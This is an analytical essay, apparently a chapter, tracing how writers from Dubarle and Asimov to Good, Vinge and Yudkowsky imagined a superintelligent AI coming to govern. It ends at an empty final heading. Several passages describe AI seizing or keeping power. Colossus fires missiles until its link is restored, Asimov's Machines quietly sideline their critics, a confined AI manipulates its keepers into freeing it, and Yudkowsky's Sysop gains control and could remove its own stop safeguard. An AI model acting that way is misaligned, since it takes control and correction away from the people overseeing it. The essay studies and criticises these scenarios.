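# How AI risk thinkers have imagined a sovereign superintelligence coming to power

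## What it means for an AI to govern, and how to compare accounts of it

Since the late 1940s, scientists, philosophers and novelists have described how a machine might come to govern human affairs. Their accounts differ so much that they can seem unrelated. In some, a laboratory switches on an AI that redesigns itself and remakes the world within days, before most people have heard of it. In others, the machine takes over gradually. For example, a government hands its tax office over to software, then planning, then procurement, and some years later a minister who wants to overrule the software finds that none of the remaining staff know how.

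Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argued for something close to the sudden version in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). The gradual version at least loosely resembles a present policy. The United Arab Emirates wants, within two years, to move half of its government operations, services and tasks to agentic AI, which carries out long tasks by itself. The plan covers strategy and policy as well as paperwork, according to the news report *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). By November 2026 the country had enlisted 17 partners for the plan, as Dhanusha Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap*. The official line is "Human leads, AI enables", so nobody has announced a transfer of power. Whether one could happen anyway is hard to discuss without some vocabulary.

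### Superintelligence, alignment and takeoff

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) quotes the usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which covers any kind of mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". A program that beats every biochemist at predicting how proteins fold but can do nothing else doesn't qualify. The paper classes it, along with the pocket calculator, as a "savant".

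*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, sets a higher bar. A superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. According to the paper, one superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so "an AI" in these accounts could be more like a civil service than a single official. The paper also describes superintelligence as neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, so a writer still has to explain how a very clever system came to be in charge.

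*Strategic AGI typology*, a page on the alignment reference site Arbital, describes alignment as the problem of creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". If told to shorten hospital waiting lists, an aligned AI would get patients treated sooner, while a misaligned one might remove their names from the lists.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It is fast if an AI matches a good programmer in March and outclasses every research institute on Earth by June, and slow if the same climb takes thirty years. Yudkowsky thought that takeoff, if it happened at all, would probably look fast to a human, partly because processors run so quickly. A two-gigahertz core gets through about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. These differ by a factor of ten thousand, which Yudkowsky considered a narrow window. His core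 argument did not depend on a one-week takeoff, though, and would still have held for a two-year one. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether to expect explosive change over months or slow shifts over decades. The difference matters for who governs, because a parliament could hardly debate and pass laws in a week, but over thirty years it could do so many times or keep putting it off.

### An AI that acts and an AI that rules

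An AI governs if it has the final say over public affairs, whether or not it rules openly. If an AI sets a country's budget and no one can reject that budget, the AI governs, even if a president signs it.

An AI does not govern just because it holds a government title. Albania launched a chatbot named Diella in January 2025 and made it a cabinet minister later that year. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), Prime Minister Edi Rama expects Diella eventually to help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, but the government has not fully explained how. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an Albanian government text on the new procurement system, gives Diella a role at every stage from technical specifications to the assessment of bids, but says humans will still make the decisions.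 If practice matches that text, Diella does not govern, despite being a minister.

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts advanced AIs by how they work with their users. An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a very narrow one. A genie carries out one high-level command, such as building a bridge, and then waits for the next. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" in pursuit of broad, possibly very long-range goals. An AI would be a sovereign if someone told it to keep the oceans healthy and left it to decide what that required over the next century.

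A tool AI works like ordinary software and has no goals of its own. The stock example is Google Maps, which Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, used in a 2012 essay. Katja Grace excerpts the essay in her reading-group notes *Superintelligence 16* (2014). In Karnofsky's analysis, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure. The tool then displays the answer for a person to use or ignore, while the agent carries it out. The term has since broadened. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) applies it to any AI that stays a controllable instrument for human use, including a bot that bids in auctions by itself, which Karnofsky would presumably have called an agent.

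"Sovereign" is the most confusing term, because in ordinary English a sovereign is a ruler, while Bostrom uses the word for any AI that acts without waiting for orders. An entry on autonomous AI at the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, explains the word as "self-sovereign" and warns against confusing it with any form of social governance. Grace points out in *Superintelligence 15* (2014) that an AI that works in an office and never takes over anything would also count as a sovereign. Grace suggests that the types differ in roughly two ways: how far the AI pursues goals, and how much say people continue to have in what it does. Neither is a measure of how much power the AI has over anyone else.

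A sufficiently powerful genie with a single owner can make that owner a dictator, even though it sounds like the modest option because it does only what it is told. Bostrom's comparison of the types lists the genie as a source of great power that might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one party dominate the world. Yudkowsky is blunter in Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development*, where the people directing an obedient AI might give in to the temptation of "declaring themselves God-Emperors". In that case a human governs and the AI obeys, but everyone else may be no safer.

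Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no one is strong enough to challenge. It need not be uniform internally, or even noticeable. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. An ordinary world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

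Sovereign, governing AI and singleton are therefore separate properties, and a case can have any of them without the others.

| Case | Sovereign (acts without waiting for orders) | Governing AI (has the final say) | Singleton (one agency at the top of the world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that handles an office's correspondence by itself | Yes | No | No |
| A genie that conquers the world for its owner | No | No | Yes |
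| An AI with a standing mandate to rule one country among many | Yes | Yes | No |
| A superintelligent machine that no one can challenge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A democratic world republic | No | No | Yes |

The oracle does not fit the table well. It can affect the world only through its user, as *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) explains, but it may still do harm by manipulating that user. Suppose a cabinet puts every decision to an oracle. If the ministers can reject its advice, and sometimes do, they are still governing. If they always follow it and can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one, it is much less clear that they are. One participant in Grace's reading group worried about questions that have no simple true answer, where the choice of what to tell people will change the world. The participant wrote that an oracle making such choices is "moonlighting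 as a sovereign".

### Four questions, tried on an invented case

The same four questions apply to every account, whether its events are sudden or slow: who builds the AI, by what steps it gains power, who authorises it, and whether people could take the power back.

An imaginary low-lying republic buys an AI from a foreign company to run its flood defences. The AI does this well, and after two years the government lets it decide where people may build, because flood risk depends on that. After four years it also allocates the public works budget, because new housing needs roads and sewers. By the sixth year it drafts so many decisions, on such short deadlines, that ministers sign them without reading them.

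The builder is a foreign company, which answers to its shareholders and to another country's laws. This matters because whoever builds an AI has the first chance to set its goals and may keep a way to change them later. It also matters what kind of organization the builder is. IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that Albanian prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. The investigation continues, and Diella's own development is not among the tenders in question.

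An AI's route is the series of steps by which it gains governing power. In the republic, the route is delegation, and a sensible official might accept the reason for each step. This route requires no conquest and possibly no superintelligence. Another writer could have the same AI take over the power grid's computers and dictate terms in a single weekend. The route is usually the part of an account that a sceptic can check, by asking whether each step could really happen.

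The republic only partly authorised the AI's role in government. Parliament voted for the flood contract and ministers extended it twice by decree, but nobody voted for the sum of these decisions, which changed who governs. A formal right to approve may also give less control than it appears to. Arbital makes this point about plans to have an outside body oversee an AI's programmers. The overseers may face the same temptations as the programmers, so the AI should need both sides' agreement in practice, not just formally, before it carries out a task. If one side could rebuild the technology within a month to obey itself alone, the other side's veto would mean little. The republic's parliament is in that position if the company can change the AI overnight with an update.

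The republic could legally take the power back with a simple majority vote. In practice, doing so would probably take several years and depend on good weather, because the engineers who used to run the pumps have retired and switching the AI off in the storm season would flood the capital.

Some writers consider deliberately giving up the ability to reverse an AI's rule. According to an Alignment Forum entry, building an autonomous, well-meaning AI means trusting it over its programmers in any conflict and accepting the removal of every off-switch except those it voluntarily keeps. The benefit is that the programmers could no longer abuse it. The entry advises against trying this with the first such AI, because its makers would have to get it right and also know that they had.

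The republic's AI probably began to govern some time between the fourth year and the sixth, when ministers stopped being able to refuse, though the exact day is hard to name. The answers to the four questions also vary independently. For example, a slow route can lack any real authorisation, as this one does, and a referendum could in principle install a superintelligence overnight.

### Forecasts, proposals, warnings and stories

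Writers describe machine rule for different purposes, so a fair objection to one kind of account may not apply to another. Some accounts are forecasts, which claim that something will probably happen. For example, Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and in 2005 he judged this "more likely true than not". He was not recommending it, since he acknowledged in the same paper that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

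A proposal is a claim about what people should do. The Emirates' target is a proposal with a deadline, and it is better evidence of what officials want than of what they will achieve. A warning describes what will happen unless somebody prevents it. Warnings are hard to judge afterwards, because one that people heeded looks the same years later as one that was wrong from the start. A story has to hold a reader's attention, so its author may choose a route to power because it makes a good plot. The story can still shape what engineers and ministers later think possible.

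A single text can do several of these things at once. In 2008 Yudkowsky described a "default case" and a "desired case" of takeoff. In the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift until it becomes clever enough to lock them in permanently. In the desired case, researchers with deep insight build a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence designed to have and keep benevolent goals. Yudkowsky offers the default case as a forecast and a warning, and the desired case as an aim, so a critic who objects that the desired case is unlikely has not yet disagreed with him.

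The flood-defence republic could also serve any of these purposes. As a forecast, it would need evidence that ministries do stop reading what they sign, and as a proposal, someone willing to defend the sixth year in parliament.

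## Machine rule in cybernetics and fiction, 1947–1993

One of the earliest detailed accounts of government by computer appeared in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, in Dominique Dubarle's review of *Cybernetics* by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. The book, published about nine weeks earlier, set out a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. Dubarle was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' short biography, *DUBARLE Dominique*. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly any true computers existed at the time, and none in France.

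### Dubarle's machine for governing

Dubarle began with machines that already worked or soon might. An anti-aircraft predictor estimated where a pilot who knew he was under fire would fly next. Other machines might run a postal cheque office or beat an average chess player. All of them gathered information and turned it into a result, which could be a decision. Dubarle then asked why such a machine should not be given figures on production and markets, along with the average psychology of the population, and used to work out what would probably happen next. A large enough version, a "machine à gouverner" (machine for governing), might cover every political decision in a country or on the whole planet.

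Dubarle also explained how the machine would gain power. His argument, in an article reprinted in full in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), rests on game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of players who each choose a strategy against the others. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every field and the only one able to coordinate all the rest. Everyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, so the state would not need police to enforce it. A shipping firm that ignored the plan, for example, might find that every port and customer had already committed to someone else.

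Dubarle doubted that this would work soon, because people change the rules of the human game as they play it and the Gallup poll had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. Dubarle thought the predictions could stay stable only if most people were either so unaware of what was going on that skilled players could exploit them, or willing to leave the decisions to a privileged few. Dubarle feared a world state that would be worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly, but proposed only that the cybernetics teams take on some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher. Triclot recounts that by September 1950 Dubarle was much calmer and wrote in the review *Esprit* that the means for such a government had hardly begun to exist.

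In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener quoted the friar at length but disagreed about where the danger lay. In the revised edition of 1954, he called the machine "far too crude and imperfect" to take control of humanity by itself. He feared instead "a human being or a block of human beings" who would use it to control everyone else. Leaders might even do this without the machine, through political techniques as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He thought groups of men on both sides of the Cold War were already doing something like this by applying game theory mechanically to policy.

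However, Wiener's reassurance about the machine itself was limited to the present. He wrote that people were saved from domination by it "so far" because it could not yet take account of the great range of things that people might do. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he considered machines that learn. A chess machine with the rules built in as fixed constraints can learn new tactics and will still play chess. Without those constraints, it may change without notice into a machine that does something else entirely. A decision machine that cannot learn will take its instructions literally, with results like those in "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. One that can learn "will in no way be obliged" to decide as its owners would have done. Wiener therefore had most of the grounds for fearing the machine itself,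 but he did not think the machines of his day justified that fear.

The phrase was still in use in France in October 1980, when Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the country's elite school for civil servants, used it in *Le Monde* to warn about government databases. France had 120,000 automated files, and the average citizen appeared in 200 of them. Kalfon argued that such machines made their owners more effective without making them wiser, and that officials who hid behind a computer were giving up their freedom to choose. Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted this article too, and presented the Covid-era health pass as the next step on the same path.

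### A product, a planner and a deterrent

Novelists did not have to settle whether such a machine would work. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947, a year before Dubarle's review, begins with a new shop in a small town that offers humanoids, small black robots that run the business themselves and will do any job for anyone. Their motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." A single brain on a distant planet controls them all.

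Underhill, the main character, sells an older kind of robot, and his business collapses in about a day. The humanoids offer every home in the city a free trial. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. A customer wants her money back. The humanoids have deposited a large sum at the local bank, which then refuses to keep financing Underhill. They ask him to sign over his property in exchange for their service, and when he refuses, one tells him, "You have no choice, really." The trucking company has already signed. When Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid pulls him over and explains that it is helping the police "temporarily", until the humanoids supervise everybody and nobody needs police.

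The humanoids thus acquire private property first and then public authority, without a vote on either. Each customer has a sensible reason to accept a free servant, but none has agreed to live in a town where humanoids run every business, drive every car and do all the policing. The humanoids' inventor, who has come to regret them, tries to destroy the central brain and fails. Taking the power back is also hard because the humanoids operate on the brains of people who resist, and can remove even the memory of rebellion, as Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* recounts. The essay compares the humanoids' motto with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. The rules are much the same, but Asimov used them to imagine a far happier outcome.

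Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", in which governments have delegated control of the economy to four enormous computers called the Machines, one for each region of the world. Unemployment is negligible, and there is no war. It no longer matters who owns a factory, because its owner can only sensibly use it as the Machines direct. Stephen Byerley, the world's Co-ordinator, says that people follow the Machines not because "men were forced to" but because they know it is wise.

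No one can check the Machines' work. Mathematicians designed a calculating brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and continued for ten steps, until the details were beyond human control. Byerley is worried about some small errors. A canal in Mexico is two months late, and waste in the Asian food industry has risen about a hundredfold, but only to roughly a tenth of one per cent of output. When he asks one of the Machines to explain a mistake, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

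Byerley's regional deputies disagree about how much they depend on the Machines. In Shanghai, Ching Hso-lin admits that his job is largely a sinecure. In Africa, Lincoln Ngoma insists that his region could manage without its Machine, only more slowly, but nobody tests this. At the end, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the errors are deliberate. She says the Machines are quietly moving their opponents out of positions of influence, as gently as possible, because humanity would suffer if it lost the Machines. One apparent victim is the canal's engineer, a member of an anti-Machine society, who swore that the Machine had changed its answer. Calvin approves, but a reader might object that governments authorised the Machines only to give economic advice, and the Machines now manage their own opposition as well.

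In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American president gives a computer complete control of the country's nuclear weapons. The idea is that a machine will not panic and no enemy will doubt its threat to retaliate. For the same reason, its builders seal it inside a mountain with its own power supply, where nobody can interfere with it. Colossus soon finds that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine. The two demand a link and begin to share what they know. When the governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. From then on Colossus gives orders to everyone, including the president.

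The president has the authority to install Colossus, but only as a deterrent. Nobody can take the power back because the bunker built to protect the machine from Soviet saboteurs also keeps out American engineers. D. F. Parkhill's non-fiction book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*, published the same year, is more optimistic about linking the two countries' machines. Parkhill imagined that the American and Soviet military computer systems might one day form a single system for keeping the peace under the United Nations, whereas in Jones's novel the linked machines give the orders.

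Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, have no such moment of transfer. The Culture is a rich interstellar society in which vastly intelligent machines called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds, and people do more or less as they like. It was founded thousands of years in the past. Banks sketched that history in a 1994 essay, "A Few Notes on the Culture", but the novels are about how such a society lives and treats its neighbours. Whether the Minds govern is also less clear than it looks. Citizens can call a vote on any issue, and they voted on whether to fight the war in the first novel, but they depend on Minds for nearly all their information and for the air they breathe. The novels can make life under machines seem attractive, but they offer little help on how to get there from a world of parliaments and companies.

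### From handing over power to losing it

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains an essay on how machines might come to dominate people. Wiener thought it incisive but unscientific, and read it as describing machines that conquer by using people as their working parts. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had helped to found computer science, took Butler more literally. In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he suggested that once machines had started to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He said almost nothing about how this would happen, and did not explain what the machines would control first or who would let them.

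I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, proposed a mechanism by which machines could overtake people. His 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

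Good's argument for an intelligence explosion works only if the gains from one machine to the next do not shrink too quickly. He did not state this premise, and his definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee it, yet he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. Suppose a machine that scores 100 designs one that scores 140, which designs one that scores 160, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good requires, but none ever reaches 180.

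Good's claim about the last invention held only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition makes more sense if the first machine is docile and its advice concerns its successors, since a docile machine hardly needs controlling and a hostile one would have no reason to give honest advice. But the paper also opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1970 Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose.

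Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, quoted Good's argument in "The Coming Technological Singularity", a 1993 essay for a NASA symposium. He rejected its comforting part, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end soon afterwards. He called that point the "Singularity" and said the old ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it.

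Vinge also considered confining the machine or building in rules like Asimov's, but doubted that either would work. A confined machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise helpful-looking advice that would happen to set it free. He suspected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He thought laws against the research would also fail, because its economic and military advantages were too great for everyone to give up. He preferred using computers to make people more intelligent, though he saw dangers in this too.

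In the stories by Williamson, Asimov and Jones, a bank, a government or a president has to give away authority or property. A sceptic can ask whether they would. Good and Vinge moved attention to what happens inside the machine, a process that a researcher might start without anyone having agreed to let a computer run anything. The question of who authorises the machine's rule then hardly arises, and any plan for taking the power back has to be ready before the machine is switched on.

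The earlier and later ideas overlapped. Asimov's ten generations of brains already come close to Good's mechanism, and John W. Campbell, the editor who published Williamson's story, had himself written one in 1935 about a machine that improves itself faster and faster. In an earlier, 1959 version of his argument, Good still expected people to hand the problems of science and technology over to machines. The competitive pressures Vinge described also work through companies and armies that choose to automate. Good and Vinge seem to have thought that a superintelligent machine would find a way to control a tax office or an army, but neither gave much detail about how.

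### What later writers cite

Later writers on AI risk cite Good and Vinge far more readily than the stories. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* both use Good's argument. Yudkowsky has said that he first met the idea of the Singularity as a teenager, in one of Vinge's books. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s, and to Vinge in particular. They consider it a scandal that this science-fiction dream still shapes the discussion. Their account gives Vinge a little too much credit, since Good had published the central argument 28 years before Vinge, but Vinge did more to spread it.

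Turing's 1951 remark appears in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell also cites Wiener, though chiefly for a 1960 article on machines that pursue the wrong purpose, which is closer to the Monkey's Paw than to Dubarle's review. Dubarle's later readers seem to have been mostly French. Triclot notes that even two leading histories of information technology in government omit the review, because it falls outside the period or the country they cover.

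The fiction's influence is harder to trace. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, named "With Folded Hands" and *Colossus* in a 1984 afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, as stories about machines that put their own goals ahead of people's. Writers on AI risk often mention Asimov, but usually for the Three Laws rather than the Machines that run the economy. Farrell and Shalizi include Banks's first Culture novel in a list of excellent fiction about possible futures, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed another, *The Player of Games*, in a 2024 essay. These citations show that people read the books, but not that anyone took a plan for machine government from them.

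## Yudkowsky's Sysop scenario of 2001

At least one novel influenced a plan for machine government. In Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, from the late 1990s, most people have uploaded their minds and live as software. Yudkowsky (2004) wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the novel first gave him the idea of basing an AI's goals on what people want, and told readers to "blame the next billion years on him," meaning Egan.

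Yudkowsky had already argued with the novel in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design document of nearly 280 pages for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit where he worked. Most of it is about how to give an AI benevolent goals that survive as it rewrites itself. About eight pages describe what the AI might then do with the world, in far more detail than Good or Vinge had.

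### From seed AI to Sysop

The account starts with a seed AI, a program that can understand and improve its own code. If it grows well past human level and remains Friendly, it becomes what Yudkowsky calls a Transition Guide, a bridge between present-day humanity and whatever comes next. The Guide has to decide how the future should go and how much of the future anyone should decide. Yudkowsky expected it to seek great power, and saw no good reason why it should not "race at maximum speed" to superintelligence and as much material power as it could get, though he allowed that it might conclude it should never acquire such power.

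He thought the Guide would probably then create a Sysop (short for system operator), a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. The document's glossary calls it a "living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". An ordinary operating system stops one program from overwriting another's memory. Similarly, under the Sysop you could do anything you liked with your own matter, but if you tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, you would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy. The Sysop would also carry out requests, including requests to become superintelligent, unless they broke its rules. For example, it would refuse to kill someone or to upload a person against their will.

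The route has four steps:

1. The Transition Guide develops nanotechnology, which here means machines that build things atom by atom, along whatever path takes the least time and material.
2. It builds a Sysop or turns itself into one.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with tiny machines.
4. Everyone then gets a choice: upload and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System, or stay behind on "Old Earth", perhaps just to think it over.

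Yudkowsky gave the most practical detail about the first step. An AI that had solved the protein folding problem could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into proteins, so it would have nanotechnology as soon as the laboratories could deliver. This timeline now looks too short. Programs have become very good at predicting how proteins fold, and no such nanotechnology has followed, though a superintelligence might do more with the same knowledge. He said much less about the second and third steps. For the fourth, he worked out some property law. Because software minds could impoverish themselves within seconds by making copies, anyone who created a new citizen would have to give it a minimum allotment of matter and computing power.

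### Why one superintelligence and not many

Egan's uploaded people live in polises, computers perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds or more. No one rules all the polises, yet they are at peace. Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains this peace. Being free, immortal and rich might not pacify everybody, and a single aggressor could start a war.

He then imagined that each seed AI founds a polis with its own idea of Friendliness. In his sequence, most of the AIs are good, two are "evil solipsist" AIs, and the fifteenth is an aggressor that consumes everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. He compared this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up.

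Yudkowsky gave no probabilities, so the figures here are only illustrative. If each superintelligence has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, independently of the others, the chance that none of *n* superintelligences is an aggressor is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 37% for 100 superintelligences and under 1% for 500. Reducing the risk from each one to 0.1% only delays the problem, because the chance of having no aggressor still falls to 37% once there are 1,000.

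The result depends heavily on the AIs' risks being independent. If all 100 are copies of one design with a 1% chance of being aggressive, the chance of no aggressor is 99%, and another 400 copies would not change it. The risk also has to stay roughly constant from one AI to the next. If, for example, earlier AIs help to check later ones, so that each is half as risky as the one before, the chance of never meeting an aggressor stays near 98%, however many there are. But Yudkowsky had some reason to expect later AIs to be riskier, because he thought computing power would become so cheap that eventually "any good hacker" might be able to build one.

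A single aggressor is also much less of a threat if defence beats attack. Yudkowsky thought attack had done better in the twentieth century, since no shield can withstand a direct hit from a nuclear weapon, but he wrote that at the limits of technology "It could go either way." He therefore had a second argument for a Sysop, which applies if defence wins. The rulers of a "hell polis" behind a perfect shield could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could stop them. A Sysop would step in as soon as anyone tried this.

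The two arguments leave out the case in which a polis might be able to hold off any one neighbour but not fifty of them acting together. The others could then contain an aggressor or break open a hell polis, provided they found out in time and agreed to act. States now deal with one another in roughly this way, which is only partly reassuring. Yudkowsky has since argued that superintelligences might well keep a balance of power among themselves, but that their coalition would leave humans out.

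The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg (2001) made a related objection in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, posted to a mailing list for Extropians, enthusiasts for transforming humanity through technology. He doubted that the dangerous technologies would be instantly devastating. He expected disasters but also countermeasures, and thought it dangerous to present the Sysop as the only realistic alternative to global death. Brian Atkins (2001) replied under the same title on behalf of the Singularity Institute. He considered Sandberg's alternative a gamble, because humanity's survival of nuclear weapons so far did not show that it would survive six billion individuals with far greater powers. Atkins compared the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what grows on top of it.

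Sandberg also doubted that a Sysop could do its job. An enlightened despot needs to know what everybody wants, so the AI would have to process about as much information as the whole of society, and grow as society grew. Atkins thought it only needed to be as intelligent as the most complex single being in its territory. But Jim Fehlinger (2001) had already pointed out in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* that it would presumably have to out-think any group of its clients, or they could conspire against it. If so, Sandberg's estimate is probably closer than Atkins's.

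The Sysop could also turn out badly. If it has the same 1% chance of doing so as each of 100 polises, a single Sysop is much safer in a world where any aggressor can destroy everyone. If polises can defend themselves, the advantage is less clear. A hundred equal polises would include one hell on average, whereas a single Sysop would bring a 1% chance that the entire Solar System is a hell, with nobody left outside it. The expected number of victims is the same in both cases.

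### Fear of power

Yudkowsky knew that many people would object to any one mind having so much power. He thought they were right to fear this in humans, because evolution had given humans a tendency to abuse power. He considered the fear of minds in general unfounded, because an AI would not share that history. Later that year, in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that humans have a "phobia of minds" and feel safe with a law of physics but not with a superintelligence that has no wish to boss them around, even though its motives might be just as reliable.

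Yudkowsky acknowledged that his case for a race to power depended on the claim that only humans can be corrupted by power. But even if this is true, an AI that is not corrupt and has no love of power might still misuse it because it has the wrong goal. *Creating Friendly AI* itself gives an example in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and the AI turns the whole Solar System into computer hardware to do so, killing everyone.

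Yudkowsky also maintained that the programmers would not decide whether there should be a Sysop. In September 2000, he had still proposed "building a Sysop instructed to be friendly while preserving individual rights" (Yudkowsky 2000, *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*). *Creating Friendly AI* presents the Sysop only as his prediction of what a Friendly AI would choose. The AI would want a Sysop for its results, and would drop the idea if someone showed that aggressors and hell polises were not a real problem. If it were true that "No one entity can be trusted with power", the AI would set up many independent civilisations instead.

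Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: QUES: CFAI*, wrote that *Creating Friendly AI* was meant to answer the question of how to make sure "that it doesn't matter who the programmers are". This mattered to him because a few programmers would be standing in for all of humanity, and if they built their own moral outlook into the AI, they would be stealing the future from everyone else.

However, someone could agree that life under the Sysop would be excellent and still object that nobody had asked them. Yudkowsky's own list of "factual statements" that could count against a Sysop includes another objection that doesn't depend on predicting its results, the claim that imposing any one underlying moral rule is unacceptable. An AI that has learned from its programmers to treat consent as one more factor in a forecast has arguably already taken a side in this dispute.

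### Who gets a say

The four steps involve no vote, state, treaty or company. The programmers do their work before the first step. Everyone else has a choice only in the last step, after the tiny machines have swept the Earth, when they can choose where to live under the Sysop but not whether to have one. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to keep an unobtrusive presence on Old Earth too, in case somebody there tried to use a home computer to create an AI that could suffer.

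People could not simply leave, either. When Justin Corwin, another member of the list, asked why he couldn't escape in a starship, Yudkowsky (2001) asked in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* what Corwin would build it from, since all the matter in the Solar System would be "SysopMatter", and so would anything he made with it at another star. Fehlinger asked whether the Sysop's clients could unanimously decide to ditch it. Yudkowsky replied to his worries in general terms, saying that if the arrangement broke down badly enough, the AI itself would agree to give up the role, and people could then go their own way.

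The main check on the process comes earlier, and the programmers control it. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI which normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day should stop and call its programmers after 50,000 that nobody has reviewed. At 51,000 it should shut down. A more mature AI would have to agree with the reasons for stopping, because it could notice such a safeguard and remove it.

Yudkowsky considered and rejected a role for governments. His chapter on policy marks both regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign. He expected Congress to demand something like unbreakable Asimov Laws, which he thought would not work, and he doubted that a court could check what mattered, such as whether the programmers were fooling themselves. He preferred to rely on the smartest researchers having the most advanced projects. He also thought that "I have a bright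 idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly as a social process. A critic could make the same objection to the AI's builders, though Yudkowsky would presumably have answered that the power was not for them.

In another message on the Earthweb thread, Yudkowsky wrote that an operating system for matter was too much power for any group of humans, "even (or especially)" the whole planet, because even benevolent people are not clever enough. The public might not hear about a takeoff until it was over. If a project unexpectedly found itself in a fast takeoff, and the news would cause a panic, Yudkowsky wanted it to call the institute's "Friendship Evangelist", who should tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky.

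According to a passage quoted in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky usually talked about the institute, or something equivalent, building the Friendly AI. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Bill Hibbard (2006) asked him whether the plan was to build AI first and have it "take over the world before governments have time to react", and if not, how anyone would enforce the design without governments.

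### How Yudkowsky came to see the scenario

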